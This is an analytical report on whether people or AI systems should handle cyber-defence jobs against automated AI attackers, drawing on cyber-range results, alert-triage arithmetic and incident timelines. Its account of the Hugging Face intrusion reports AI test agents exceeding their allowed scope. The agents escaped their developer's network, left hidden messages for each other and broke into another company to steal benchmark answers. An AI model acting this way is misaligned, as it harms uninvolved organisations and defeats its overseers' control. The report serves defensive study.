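# Human and machine advantages in defending against capable AI attackers

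## Attack, defence and what AI now does in each

Cyber defence means protecting an organisation's computers, data and services against people who try to break in, steal information or stop things from working. Until 2026, people did the planning on both sides and software carried out their instructions. Now AI models of the kind that power ordinary chatbots can plan and carry out the steps of an intrusion with little or no human direction. A system that does this is called an automated attacker. Defenders also use AI models to look for faults in their own systems and sort through warnings. Organisations therefore have to decide which defensive jobs, if any, they should still give to people. Those who think some jobs should stay with people usually point to human judgement, creativity, unpredictability or skill at deception. Whether they are right depends on what the jobs are, so this section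 describes the jobs first.

### One attack, step by step

An attack chain is the sequence of steps from first access to the attacker's goal. One example is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test AI models. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attacker has to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database, in 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones.

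An attacker begins with reconnaissance, finding out which of the organisation's systems face the internet and which of those look weak. The defender first has to find out what systems the organisation owns. It then hardens them before any attack by taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, installing software fixes, requiring stronger logins and limiting what each account can do. *Frontier AI*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, counts reducing internet exposure among the most effective measures.

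Next the attacker gains control of one machine, called the foothold. From there the attacker collects passwords and keys, uses them to reach other machines (lateral movement) and sets up further ways back in. The defender now has to detect the intrusion, using monitoring tools on the machines and the network that raise alerts about activity that may be an attack. Much of what an intruder does at this stage looks like an administrator's routine work, so somebody has to investigate whether an alert is real, whether it is connected to others from the same night, and how far the intruder has got.

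If the intrusion is real, the defender tries to contain it before the attacker reaches the database, for instance by disconnecting machines or cancelling stolen passwords. In the last stage, recovery, the defender removes whatever the attacker left behind, restores systems from backups and closes the route the attacker used.

A long attack chain gives the defender many chances to catch the attacker. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of setting off an alert that someone acts on, independently of the other steps. The attacker then completes all 32 steps without triggering such an alert with probability 0.95³², or about 19%. Real steps are not independent, because an intruder who evades a monitoring tool once can probably do it again, and an alert is useless if nobody reads it in time. But the calculation explains why a test with nobody watching the alerts favours the attacker.

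### Who does the work, and how they practise

In larger organisations, a team called the security operations centre (SOC), often working in shifts, detects, investigates and contains attacks. The IT staff who run the systems day to day do most of the hardening.

Organisations test their defences by staging attacks on themselves, in which a red team attacks and a blue team defends. Futurescot, a Scottish technology publication, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) envisages "red" AI agents that search for weaknesses and "blue" ones that detect and contain breaches at machine speed. An agent here is an AI model that can use tools to act on a computer as well as produce text.

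Capture-the-flag contests and cyber ranges are two important ways to measure skill. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams solve security puzzles, such as working out what an unfamiliar program does or breaking a weak cipher, and each solution reveals a hidden string called a flag. These contests measure single skills on small, self-contained problems. A cyber range is a simulated network with machines, accounts and protections. To get through it, an attacker has to combine many skills and recover when something fails. Ranges are the closest thing researchers have to a safe copy of a real intrusion. They seldom include an active defender (a person or system that watches and responds during the test), partly because without one, every model faces the same conditions.

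### What counts as a human advantage

"Humans are better at judgement" is too vague to test. A more usable definition compares losses. Let L be the harm that attacks do to the organisation over some period, in money or any other single measure. The human advantage in a defensive job is then

A = E[L | a machine does the job] − E[L | a person does the job]

where E means the average over everything that might happen. The attacker, the rest of the defence, the money spent and the time allowed stay the same in both cases. If A is positive, the organisation should give the job to a person.

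Suppose, for illustration, that a network faces ten intrusions a year, each costing £1 million if it succeeds, and that either a machine or a person decides when to cut off part of the network. The machine stops eight intrusions but also shuts down a healthy system five times, at £100,000 a time, for a total expected loss of £2.5 million. The person stops seven and makes one wrong shutdown, for a loss of £3.1 million. A, the machine's loss minus the person's, is minus £600,000, so the machine should have the job. If each wrong shutdown instead costs £400,000, as it might in a factory, the machine's loss rises to £4 million and the person's to £3.4 million, and A becomes plus £600,000. The advantage moves to the person even though neither performs any differently, so it depends on the setting as well as the job, and a general claim about human minds can't settle it.

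Under the conditions about cost and time, an analyst who spends a day on an alert should be compared with a model that has a day's wages to spend on computing. The analyst may well beat a model that spends a second on the alert, but that comparison isn't fair. An advantage counts under the definition wherever it comes from. A technician who knows that a certain server always malfunctions on the last day of the month has an advantage over even a very clever machine if nobody ever wrote that down.

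Complementarity is a separate matter. It is the case in which a human-machine team does better than either the person or the machine alone:

E[L | team] < min(E[L | person], E[L | machine])

Suppose a machine notices 80 of 100 intrusions and a person notices 60, but the person's 60 include 15 of the 20 that the machine missed. The person is worse at the job, so A is negative, and yet the two together notice 95. It can go the other way too. If the person notices 80 and the machine's 60 all lie within that 80, the person has a clear advantage and the machine adds nothing. (A team also costs more than either member, so the honest comparison includes a second, different machine bought with the person's salary.)

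A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, predicts that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools for finding weaknesses, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add value beyond AI. It suggests niche skills, insider threats and operations that cross into the physical world. In the terms used here, this is a guess about which jobs have a positive A. The size of the remaining areas depends first on how good the machines have become.

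### How strong automated attackers are

Much of the best public evidence comes from AISI, a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its first two cyber ranges were The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on both ranges. Each tenfold increase in the computing budget added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau.

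In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Both were easy targets because the networks were small and undefended and the attacker began with a foothold. In February, AISI had estimated from a separate set of short tasks that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability, measured in human expert time, was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin.

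AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder. It spent five months designing, building and securing the range, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. The network has three separate domains of accounts and permissions, for corporate use, management, and research and development. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software on each machine that blocks suspicious programs. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weak route deliberately left for models to find. The models were given a starting machine without login credentials and told to gain administrative control of the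 research domain.

AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these figures:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
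| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Most headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solve, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, but the medians are a better guide. GPT-5.6 Sol came out only in July, and AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompting.

Success in all twelve runs is strong evidence about this network, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage it only about one time in twenty. The result is much weaker evidence about networks in general, since every run attacked the same one.

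The way the models got in surprised AISI more than their score did. The models formed hypotheses about the systems, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI considers the results to support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the two Astra models. One of OpenAI's criteria for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

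The test has substantial limits. AISI ran the models without the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance in public use. This affects who can launch such an attack today, but not the models' underlying ability. The models' starting position matters more. A mistake in the network's configuration gave them access to internal systems that AISI had meant them to earn. They still had no credentials, but in effect they began with a foothold, so the runs are poor evidence about breaking in from outside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version of the range will test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold separately.

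AISI also turned off one of Windows' stronger protections for technical reasons, and the systems lacked fixes from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users, which left the models fewer ways in but also less to search. The models were held back by having no internet access. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human steering the agent could all improve on them.

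Nobody responded to the attacks in Zero Energy, which is its most important limit for the question of human advantage. The automated protections ran, but there was no SOC, and neither a person nor an AI system handled incidents. Zero Energy therefore tested little beyond hardening, one of the defender's five jobs. Skilled people did the hardening and experts reviewed it, but two models still got through. This result doesn't measure A, because AISI had no machine-hardened network for comparison.

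*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives some reason to think a responding defender would have mattered. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% against 85% on finding and exploiting software faults. The two models scored about the same on evasion, at 52% and 51%. If evasion scores reflect the ability to stay unnoticed on a real network, the newer model got better at breaking in but not at hiding. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with Zero Energy. The unintended foothold and the missing protections may explain some of the difference, and the two testers may mean different things by "hardened".

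In passages that KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes, the NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some proportion of UK company networks, particularly those that fall short of official security standards. It expects that defenders could detect such attacks, and it says the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. It also expects openly downloadable models to reach comparable ability during 2027. Attackers can run such models on their own machines, where defenders cannot count on the developer's safeguards.

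### What attackers are doing with AI now

Attacks on real organisations look much less sophisticated than the Zero Energy runs. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026) describes a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers use what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, software that connects an AI model to ordinary security tools. The model plans a sequence of steps, runs the tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. Developers wrote these frameworks for authorised testing.

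The AI frameworks make attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but they exploit familiar weaknesses and add no ability that a typical attacker lacked before. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) lists the usual openings: passwords left in published code, unchanged default logins, services with no login and faulty configurations. The frameworks go from finding a weakness to exploiting it in minutes, try everything they come across and adjust as soon as an attempt fails. Some of the attacks caused downtime, and others left the attacker with a foothold for later use.

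The frameworks are also noisy, generating so much traffic that they are easy to detect. However, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's warning that future frameworks may put stealth first. The agency learns of these attacks largely because organisations notice and report them, so a quiet automated attacker would tend to be missing from its evidence. It is therefore safer to say that the AI-assisted attacks defenders caught were noisy than that all such attacks are.

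The NCSC believes that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. If so, the main problem for many organisations in late 2026 is hardening work they know how to do but haven't done. A forgotten password used to be fairly safe because no human attacker had the patience to look for it.

### What AI does for defenders

The same patience also helps defenders. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, lists three uses: hardening systems, improving detection and investigation, and automating the response. AISI tried the first by having staff use several leading models over two weeks to search a test copy of its own research platform for faulty configurations. AISI reports that they found and fixed several real problems, including one in its cloud environment that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Because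 people worked alongside the models, the test shows that AI can help with hardening, but not whether the people or the models contributed more.

There is less evidence on the remaining jobs. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government account of trying these models in public-sector defence, warns that tests in artificial environments give a limited understanding of real-world use. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) says defenders "can’t use AI in the same way attackers can", because a defender's agent acts on systems that other people are using.

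## How much time a human defender has

A good decision about an attack is useless if it comes after the attacker has finished. A defender can stop an attack only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < duration of the attack

Detection lasts from the attacker's first action until an alert reaches a person or system that can deal with it. Deciding is the time spent working out what is happening and choosing a response. Acting is the time a response, such as disconnecting a group of machines, takes to have an effect. The attack lasts until the attacker reaches their goal.

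GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy took 318 minutes. A defender who detects the intruder after four hours has 78 minutes left. If disconnecting the right machines takes 15 of those minutes, an analyst has about an hour to understand the attack and choose what to disconnect. In the model's median run, which took 15.4 hours, the analyst would have more than 11 hours.

These times vary from one attack to the next, so the important measure is how often the defender acts in time. Suppose a person makes the right call in 95% of intrusions but acts in time in only half of them, while a machine makes the right call in 80% and always acts in time. The person contains 47.5% of intrusions and the machine contains 80%. The person would contain more than the machine only if they acted in time in more than 84% of intrusions (0.80 ÷ 0.95).

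### When alerts queue

So far we have assumed that the analyst has nothing else to do. In a SOC with eight analysts who each clear two alerts an hour, the team can clear 16 an hour. It can keep up with 12 new alerts an hour, but if 20 arrive, the backlog grows by four an hour. After four hours, a new alert has 16 others ahead of it and waits an hour.

That hour is enough for the defender to lose the fastest Zero Energy run. The alert that matters arrives at minute 240, waits 60 minutes and takes an analyst 30 minutes to investigate. The investigation ends at minute 330, but the attacker finished at minute 318.

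Waits also become long well before the team reaches its capacity of 16 alerts an hour. In the standard model of a queue, where alerts arrive at random and handling times vary widely, the average wait in hours is P ÷ (16 − arrivals per hour), where P is the chance that all eight analysts are busy. At 12 arrivals an hour, P is about 0.36 and the average wait is 5 minutes. At 15 arrivals, P is about 0.81 and the average wait is 48 minutes, even though the team can still keep up on average. An attacker who can easily cause a few more alerts an hour can therefore delay the response to every alert. Sorting alerts by severity helps if the tools rank the important alert highly.

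### How fast attacks are

Few organisations have published timed accounts of intrusions by automated attackers. The security company Sysdig recorded one of the fastest of these intrusions on 10 May 2026, and believes an AI agent carried out its later stages. According to Zero Hunt's retelling, *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, the attacker exploited a flaw in a publicly reachable tool for running Python code, took cloud credentials from the machine and stole a database, all in under an hour. This is a single case, reported by companies that sell security products.

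The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the attackers went from running code in one small part of the company's systems to having administrative control over several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

Test networks give more controlled timings. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), the defender had two hours on a simulated network of 37 machines because the automated attacker needed about that long when unopposed. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an attacker running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained control of 11 of the 13 machines on an undefended company network in 4 hours 11 minutes.

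| Attack | Duration | Left if detection takes four hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sysdig's case, from Zero Hunt | under 1 hour | nothing |
| 37-machine range | about 2 hours | nothing |
| 13-machine range, from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | 4 h 11 min | 11 minutes |
| Zero Energy, fastest run | 5 h 18 min | 1 h 18 min |
| Hugging Face, first code run to control of several clusters | under 13 hours | under 9 hours |
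| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median | 15.4 hours | 11.4 hours |

These attacks had different starting points and goals, so the table isn't a ranking of the attackers. It does suggest that a SOC that takes four hours to notice an intruder will sometimes be too late, whatever its analysts decide.

The range timings also come from networks where nobody fought back. When the researchers in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* gave an AI defender a 30-minute head start, one attack took 12 hours 9 minutes and reached only 6 machines. A second attack, also against an AI defender, took 4 hours 45 minutes and reached 11. These are single runs, but the first suggests that a machine's early response can buy people hours even when it fails to stop the attacker. (It failed because the defender had left a default password unchanged on the monitoring tools.)

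### The Hugging Face intrusion, from the defenders' side

The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. In the test, ExploitGym, models try to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI had turned off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers and went to get them, which OpenAI had not intended. They first had to escape OpenAI's network, so defenders at both companies had chances to stop them.

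OpenAI's first good chance to prevent the break-in came on 27 June, two weeks before it happened. A monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, both to leave each other messages and as a route into the rest of the network. There was still time to stop the run, but the on-call staff wrongly advised that there was no need to.

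The agents' heavy traffic then knocked Artifactory out late on 4 July. An alert on 5 July led responders to an unauthorised administrator account, and they took the system offline the same day. They had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, the agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt Artifactory, less than 47 hours after it came online. The responders acted quickly but closed only some of the routes. OpenAI also says its incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a series of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

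The agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's systems at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. By 17:28 on Sunday they had copied a private 731-megabyte dataset belonging to CyberGym, a related test. The last action that investigators recovered came at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the Italian IT company noze. That was 46 hours after the first command and nearly 21 hours after the agents had taken the CyberGym file. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion only after the agents had taken what they came for. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), excerpted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports that the agents accessed no customer content beyond five datasets. An attacker with the same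 access and a broader goal could have done far more damage in those 46 hours.

An AI system detected the intrusion first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort security signals, and that connecting several of these signals revealed the attack. However, noze reports from the later timeline that several tools had detected something but nobody had raised the severity of the alerts, so the signals were not connected while the attack was running. Both accounts can be true if the signals were connected late. SANS, a security training organisation, adds that the agents' early probing produced weak signals, each below the company's threshold for escalation.

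Hugging Face did not give the time of the first alert in its disclosure, so the 46 hours can't be divided between detecting, deciding and acting. As one of its fixes, the company now pages a responder within minutes of a high-severity signal on any day of the week. This suggests that at least part of the delay that weekend was between the automated alert and a person seeing it.

The volume of activity made the investigation harder. The agents carried out about 17,600 recorded actions, including 7,677 on the Saturday, an average of 320 an hour. Not all of these touched Hugging Face's systems, but if one in twenty had raised an alert, the eight analysts in the earlier example would have received 16 alerts an hour, the most they could handle. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct events from the logs, and it estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days. Its first attempt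 failed because the commercial models it tried refused to process real attack code, so responders had to switch to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, and run it on their own machines.

OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible. It learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's public disclosure on 16 July and, as a customer, asked Hugging Face the next day whether its data was safe. OpenAI's own investigation began with an alert at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July about agents that were by then attacking its internal systems. While responders investigated, agents read 956 stored secrets (14:43), took control of an underlying machine (15:59) and created an administrator account (16:48). At 17:34 an agent solved one of the ExploitGym challenges. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

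Responders took 334 minutes to get from the alert to the first containment, 16 minutes longer than the entire fastest Zero Energy run. The alert came at five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, which may explain some of the delay. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same attack.

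OpenAI has since changed how it handles alerts that staff are unsure about. Automated monitors now check the models' reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of something worrying. If the paged teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the warning is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Making containment the default limits how long they can spend deciding. The rule would also have applied to the 27 June alert, since the responders knew that the activity was real. OpenAI believes that its present monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI judged this knowing what to look for. Pausing a test also does little harm, whereas many organisations can't stop their main systems every time they are unsure for half an hour.

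### Who suffers most

Both companies had skilled staff, money and their own AI tools. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that AI will expose a different group to much greater risk: "trailing-edge organisations", firms that depend on old software, understaff their security teams and are slow to install fixes.

The argument starts from the economics of crime. Vulnerable companies far outnumber skilled attackers, so attackers choose the targets that pay. Roughly, an attack is worth making if the chance of success times the payoff exceeds the cost. Suppose attacking a small firm offers a 10% chance of $20,000, for an expected payoff of $2,000. If the attack takes $5,000 of a skilled person's time, the firm is safe however bad its defences are, and its managers may reasonably conclude that security spending is a waste. The median Zero Energy solve by GPT-6.2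 Astra cost $168 in computing. At a similar cost, the same firm becomes worth attacking, even after the criminal adds the cost of collecting the money and the risk of arrest.

Murphy and Stone also expect AI to shorten the time attackers need to turn a software fault into a working attack. If that happens, a slow organisation would still be too slow even after catching up with today's best defenders. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and only 40% used two-factor logins.

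A 2019 model by Garfinkel and Dafoe is more hopeful. In it, extra investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later, because any fixed system has a finite number of faults. In a simplified version, a system has 20 faults, each side independently has the same chance of finding each one, and the attacker gets in by finding at least one that the defender missed. When both sides have a 2% chance of finding each fault, the attacker succeeds 33% of the time. At 50% each, the attacker almost always succeeds, but at 99% each, the success rate falls to 18%. Murphy and Stone object that many firms never make the investment. If the attacker finds 99% of the faults and the defender still finds 2%, the attacker is almost certain to get in.

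Murphy and Stone argue from incentives and have no data on which firms automated attackers actually hit. The NCSC's later account of AI-assisted attacks through leaked passwords and unchanged default logins fits their argument well. But these are ordinary security failures, and a firm that fixes them promptly isn't trailing-edge in their sense, even if it uses no AI. Buying AI defence may not be enough either. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, warns that defenders may become unable to afford the best AI for everything an attacker could reach, while an attacker can still afford to use it on one part.

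### Buying time before the attack

Organisations without fast responders can slow the attack instead. Patching (installing software fixes) removes routes the attacker could use. Segmentation divides a network into parts with separate permissions, so that control of one does not give control of the next. If segmentation forced the attacker in the fastest Zero Energy run to find two more routes at three hours each, the run would take 678 minutes instead of 318. If detection still took four hours, the defender would have 438 minutes left instead of 78. People can do this work over weeks, so an analyst's speed matters much less.

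SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes from the Hugging Face case that defenders should isolate whatever runs untrusted code, give each account only the permissions it needs and use credentials that soon expire, because the attacker used familiar methods at a new speed. The details mostly support this. According to noze, at 22:43 on the Saturday a single stolen credential gave the agents administrator rights over several clusters, because somebody had mistakenly given a shared account far too many permissions. Without that mistake the agents would have needed another route, and nobody can tell how long finding one would have taken. Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

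Each measure has gaps. Patching might have blocked the known Linux fault that agents used on OpenAI's network on 19 July, but it could not have blocked the previously unknown faults in Artifactory. Once the agents had stolen Hugging Face's signing key, they could issue themselves new credentials, so making credentials expire quickly did little to stop them.

Preparation also gives defenders less time as attackers improve. The median time to solve Zero Energy fell by nearly two-thirds from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. The same hardening that would have given defenders most of two days against the first model gave them well under one day against its successor.

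## Judgement about alerts and live systems

For each alert, the defender has to decide whether it indicates an attack (triage) and, if it does, how to respond (response). People who credit humans with better judgement usually mean both decisions, but humans could turn out to be useful for only one of them, because the two are hard for different reasons. Triage is hard because attacks are rare among the events that look like attacks, and response is hard because other people are using the systems that the defender might switch off.

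### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's monitoring tools examine a million events a day, such as logins, file copies and network connections, and 100 of those events are malicious. The tools raise an alert on 99% of the malicious events and, by mistake, on 1% of the harmless ones. They catch 99 of the 100 malicious events, but they also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The company therefore gets 10,098 alerts a day, of which only 99, or 0.98%, are real.

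The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

P(attack | alert) = p·d ÷ [p·d + (1 − p)·f]

Here p is the base rate (the share of events that are malicious), d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the formula to computer security in 2000 and concluded that the false alarm rate limits what a detector can do. When p is tiny, improving d hardly helps:

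| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Alerts a day | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 1% | 10,098 | 0.98% |
| 100% | 1% | 10,099 | 0.99% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1,099 | 9.0% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 199 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 150 | 33% |

Axelsson's example was a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, with two intrusions a day that each leave traces in ten records. Even a detector that never misses an intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real.

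The eight analysts from the earlier queueing example, working round the clock at half an hour per alert, can clear 384 alerts a day. They would need 26 days to clear one day's 10,098 alerts, and would spend about 51 hours investigating for every real alert they found.

The defender's position is slightly better than that, because one intrusion usually produces several malicious events and the defender needs to recognise only one of them in time. If the 100 malicious events belong to five intrusions of 20 events each, analysts who open 384 alerts at random have about a 54% chance of opening at least one from any given intrusion, though they must still recognise it as malicious.

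Automated attackers also change the base rate of malicious events. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers would produce more log data and intrusions would probably not keep pace. Automation weakens that last assumption by making attacks easier to launch. If malicious events become ten times as common, the share of alerts that are real rises to 9%, while total alerts grow by less than a tenth. Many of the extra real alerts will be for failed attempts, though, so the analyst then has to pick out the few that succeeded.

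### What people do when most alerts are false

An analyst who closed all 10,098 alerts without reading them would be right 99% of the time. This is one reason accuracy is a poor measure of triage, and it also explains why people stop looking. Ignoring a tool that is nearly always wrong is usually sensible, but people who do so will miss the rare alert that is real.

Axelsson thought that if only a small share of alerts were real, a security officer would learn to ignore all of them, even when there were few enough to investigate. Nobody had then run experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also cited security lore from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when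 the guards are used to false alarms.

This is indirect evidence about a modern SOC, because a paper mill operator has other work to do, whereas investigating alerts is much of an analyst's job. Skilled people did fail to escalate real alerts in the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, but those incidents don't show that tiredness was the reason.

A language model can examine the ten-thousandth alert as carefully as the first. But organisations also set thresholds below which their machines ignore signals, and the early signals at Hugging Face fell below such a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both f and d, so the tool interrupts people less often but misses more.

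### What local knowledge adds

An investigation works like a second detector that runs only on the alerts. Its effect is easiest to calculate with odds:

odds of attack after learning a fact = odds before × (how often the fact holds in attacks ÷ how often it holds in false alarms)

Suppose the alert is a 3 a.m. login to a clerk's email account. Before anyone investigates, the odds of an attack are 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101. The analyst knows that the clerk is on leave. If a tenth of the staff are away on any given day and attackers steal passwords regardless of who is away, 10% of malicious logins will involve someone on leave. People on leave seldom log in, so perhaps only 0.5% of false alarms involve one. Malicious logins are therefore 20 times as likely as false alarms to involve someone on leave, which raises the odds of an attack to 20 to 101 and the chance from 1% to 17%. The analyst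 could probably settle the matter by phoning the clerk.

Local knowledge can also help engineers dismiss false alarms. Suppose 6,000 of the 9,999 false alarms come from a backup server that routinely copies enormous files every night. An engineer who knows this can dismiss them all, which raises the share of alerts that are real from 0.98% to 2.4%. But if an intruder took over the backup server, alerts about the intruder's copying could be dismissed too. A more careful engineer would dismiss only alerts about copies that go to the usual destination at the usual hour.

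A company can give an AI system both facts by connecting it to the leave calendar and writing a note about the server. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher argues that researchers should analyse false positives as deeply as true positives. A company that did this would end up with a written list of whatever is deliberately unusual, which a machine could read.

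Access to more information can greatly improve a model's judgement about alerts. Researchers at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment gave four fairly small models an alert and a summary of the network logs. The logs contained a real attack, in which somebody scouted a web server, guessed passwords and tried to get in. According to Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow*, none of the models identified the attack in any case. The researchers then let the same models investigate. One model chose from a set of prepared database queries, and could also add its own query and a text search. A second summarised the results, and a third gave a verdict or asked for more evidence. Average detection of the malicious cases rose from zero to 93%.

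So a large part of what looked like bad judgement was missing information. The harmless cases went less well. GPT-5-mini caught every malicious case in 100 runs but labelled every harmless one "uncertain". If a SOC sends uncertain cases to a person, that model saves no work on false alarms at all. (Its two labels did separate the cases perfectly, so the SOC could at least have put the "malicious" ones at the front of the queue.)

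The study also covered only one attack in one dataset, which is too little to establish a useful false alarm rate. In the million-event example, for half of the remaining alerts to be real, a filter that catches 93% of the real alerts can wrongly pass at most about 0.9% of the false ones. A model could make no mistakes on 100 harmless cases and still have a true error rate of 3%.

Machines will take longer to acquire some local knowledge. Staff may not know that a fact matters until an odd alert reminds them of it, personnel records are private, and written notes go out of date. An intruder who can edit the notes can also add a false one that describes a backup server's odd behaviour as normal. These are problems of access and upkeep, so the human advantage should shrink except in organisations that keep poor records.

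### The UK government's trials

Two UK government trials in 2026 give some evidence from real systems. Both used AI models to look for weaknesses rather than sort alerts, but judging a reported weakness is much like judging an alert, since both require deciding whether the problem is real and whether it matters on that system.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ran weekly hackathons in which teams from nine government organisations scanned published government code. *When AI leaves the lab* reports that a month of hackathons produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model usage, about £32 each. One critical weakness let an outsider run code on the automation system behind an important digital service by posting a specially structured comment. Staff already knew about other findings, and other protections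 covered them.

One team passed each code repository through six AI stages, each of which checked and challenged the one before. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism existed. This was a kind of local knowledge, which the agent could use because it had access to the material containing it. A team member still reviewed every line, checked whether the weakness was exposed, and removed false positives.

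This checking was the bottleneck, because the agents produced candidate findings far faster than people could validate them. If validating a finding took two hours of an engineer's time at £50 an hour, validation would cost about three times as much as producing the finding.

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* shows more clearly what the people contributed. It compares three methods that AISI tried on a test copy of its research platform: asking a model to review the source code, letting an agent attack the platform by itself, and having a security researcher direct the model and approve each action. The code review was the easiest to set up but ended up taking the most human time. It produced the most findings that the model rated "high" or "critical", but an experienced engineer found that many were less serious than the model had suggested or could not be exploited in practice.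 Some were deliberate trade-offs by AISI, and others were already addressed elsewhere in the code, where the model had not checked.

A model could fix the second kind of mistake by reading more of the code, but it can't discover a deliberate trade-off that way unless somebody wrote the reason down.

People mattered less for finding faults. The independent agent and the researcher-directed model found the same serious fault, which an attacker could exploit only by chaining five steps. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for under £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of model time.

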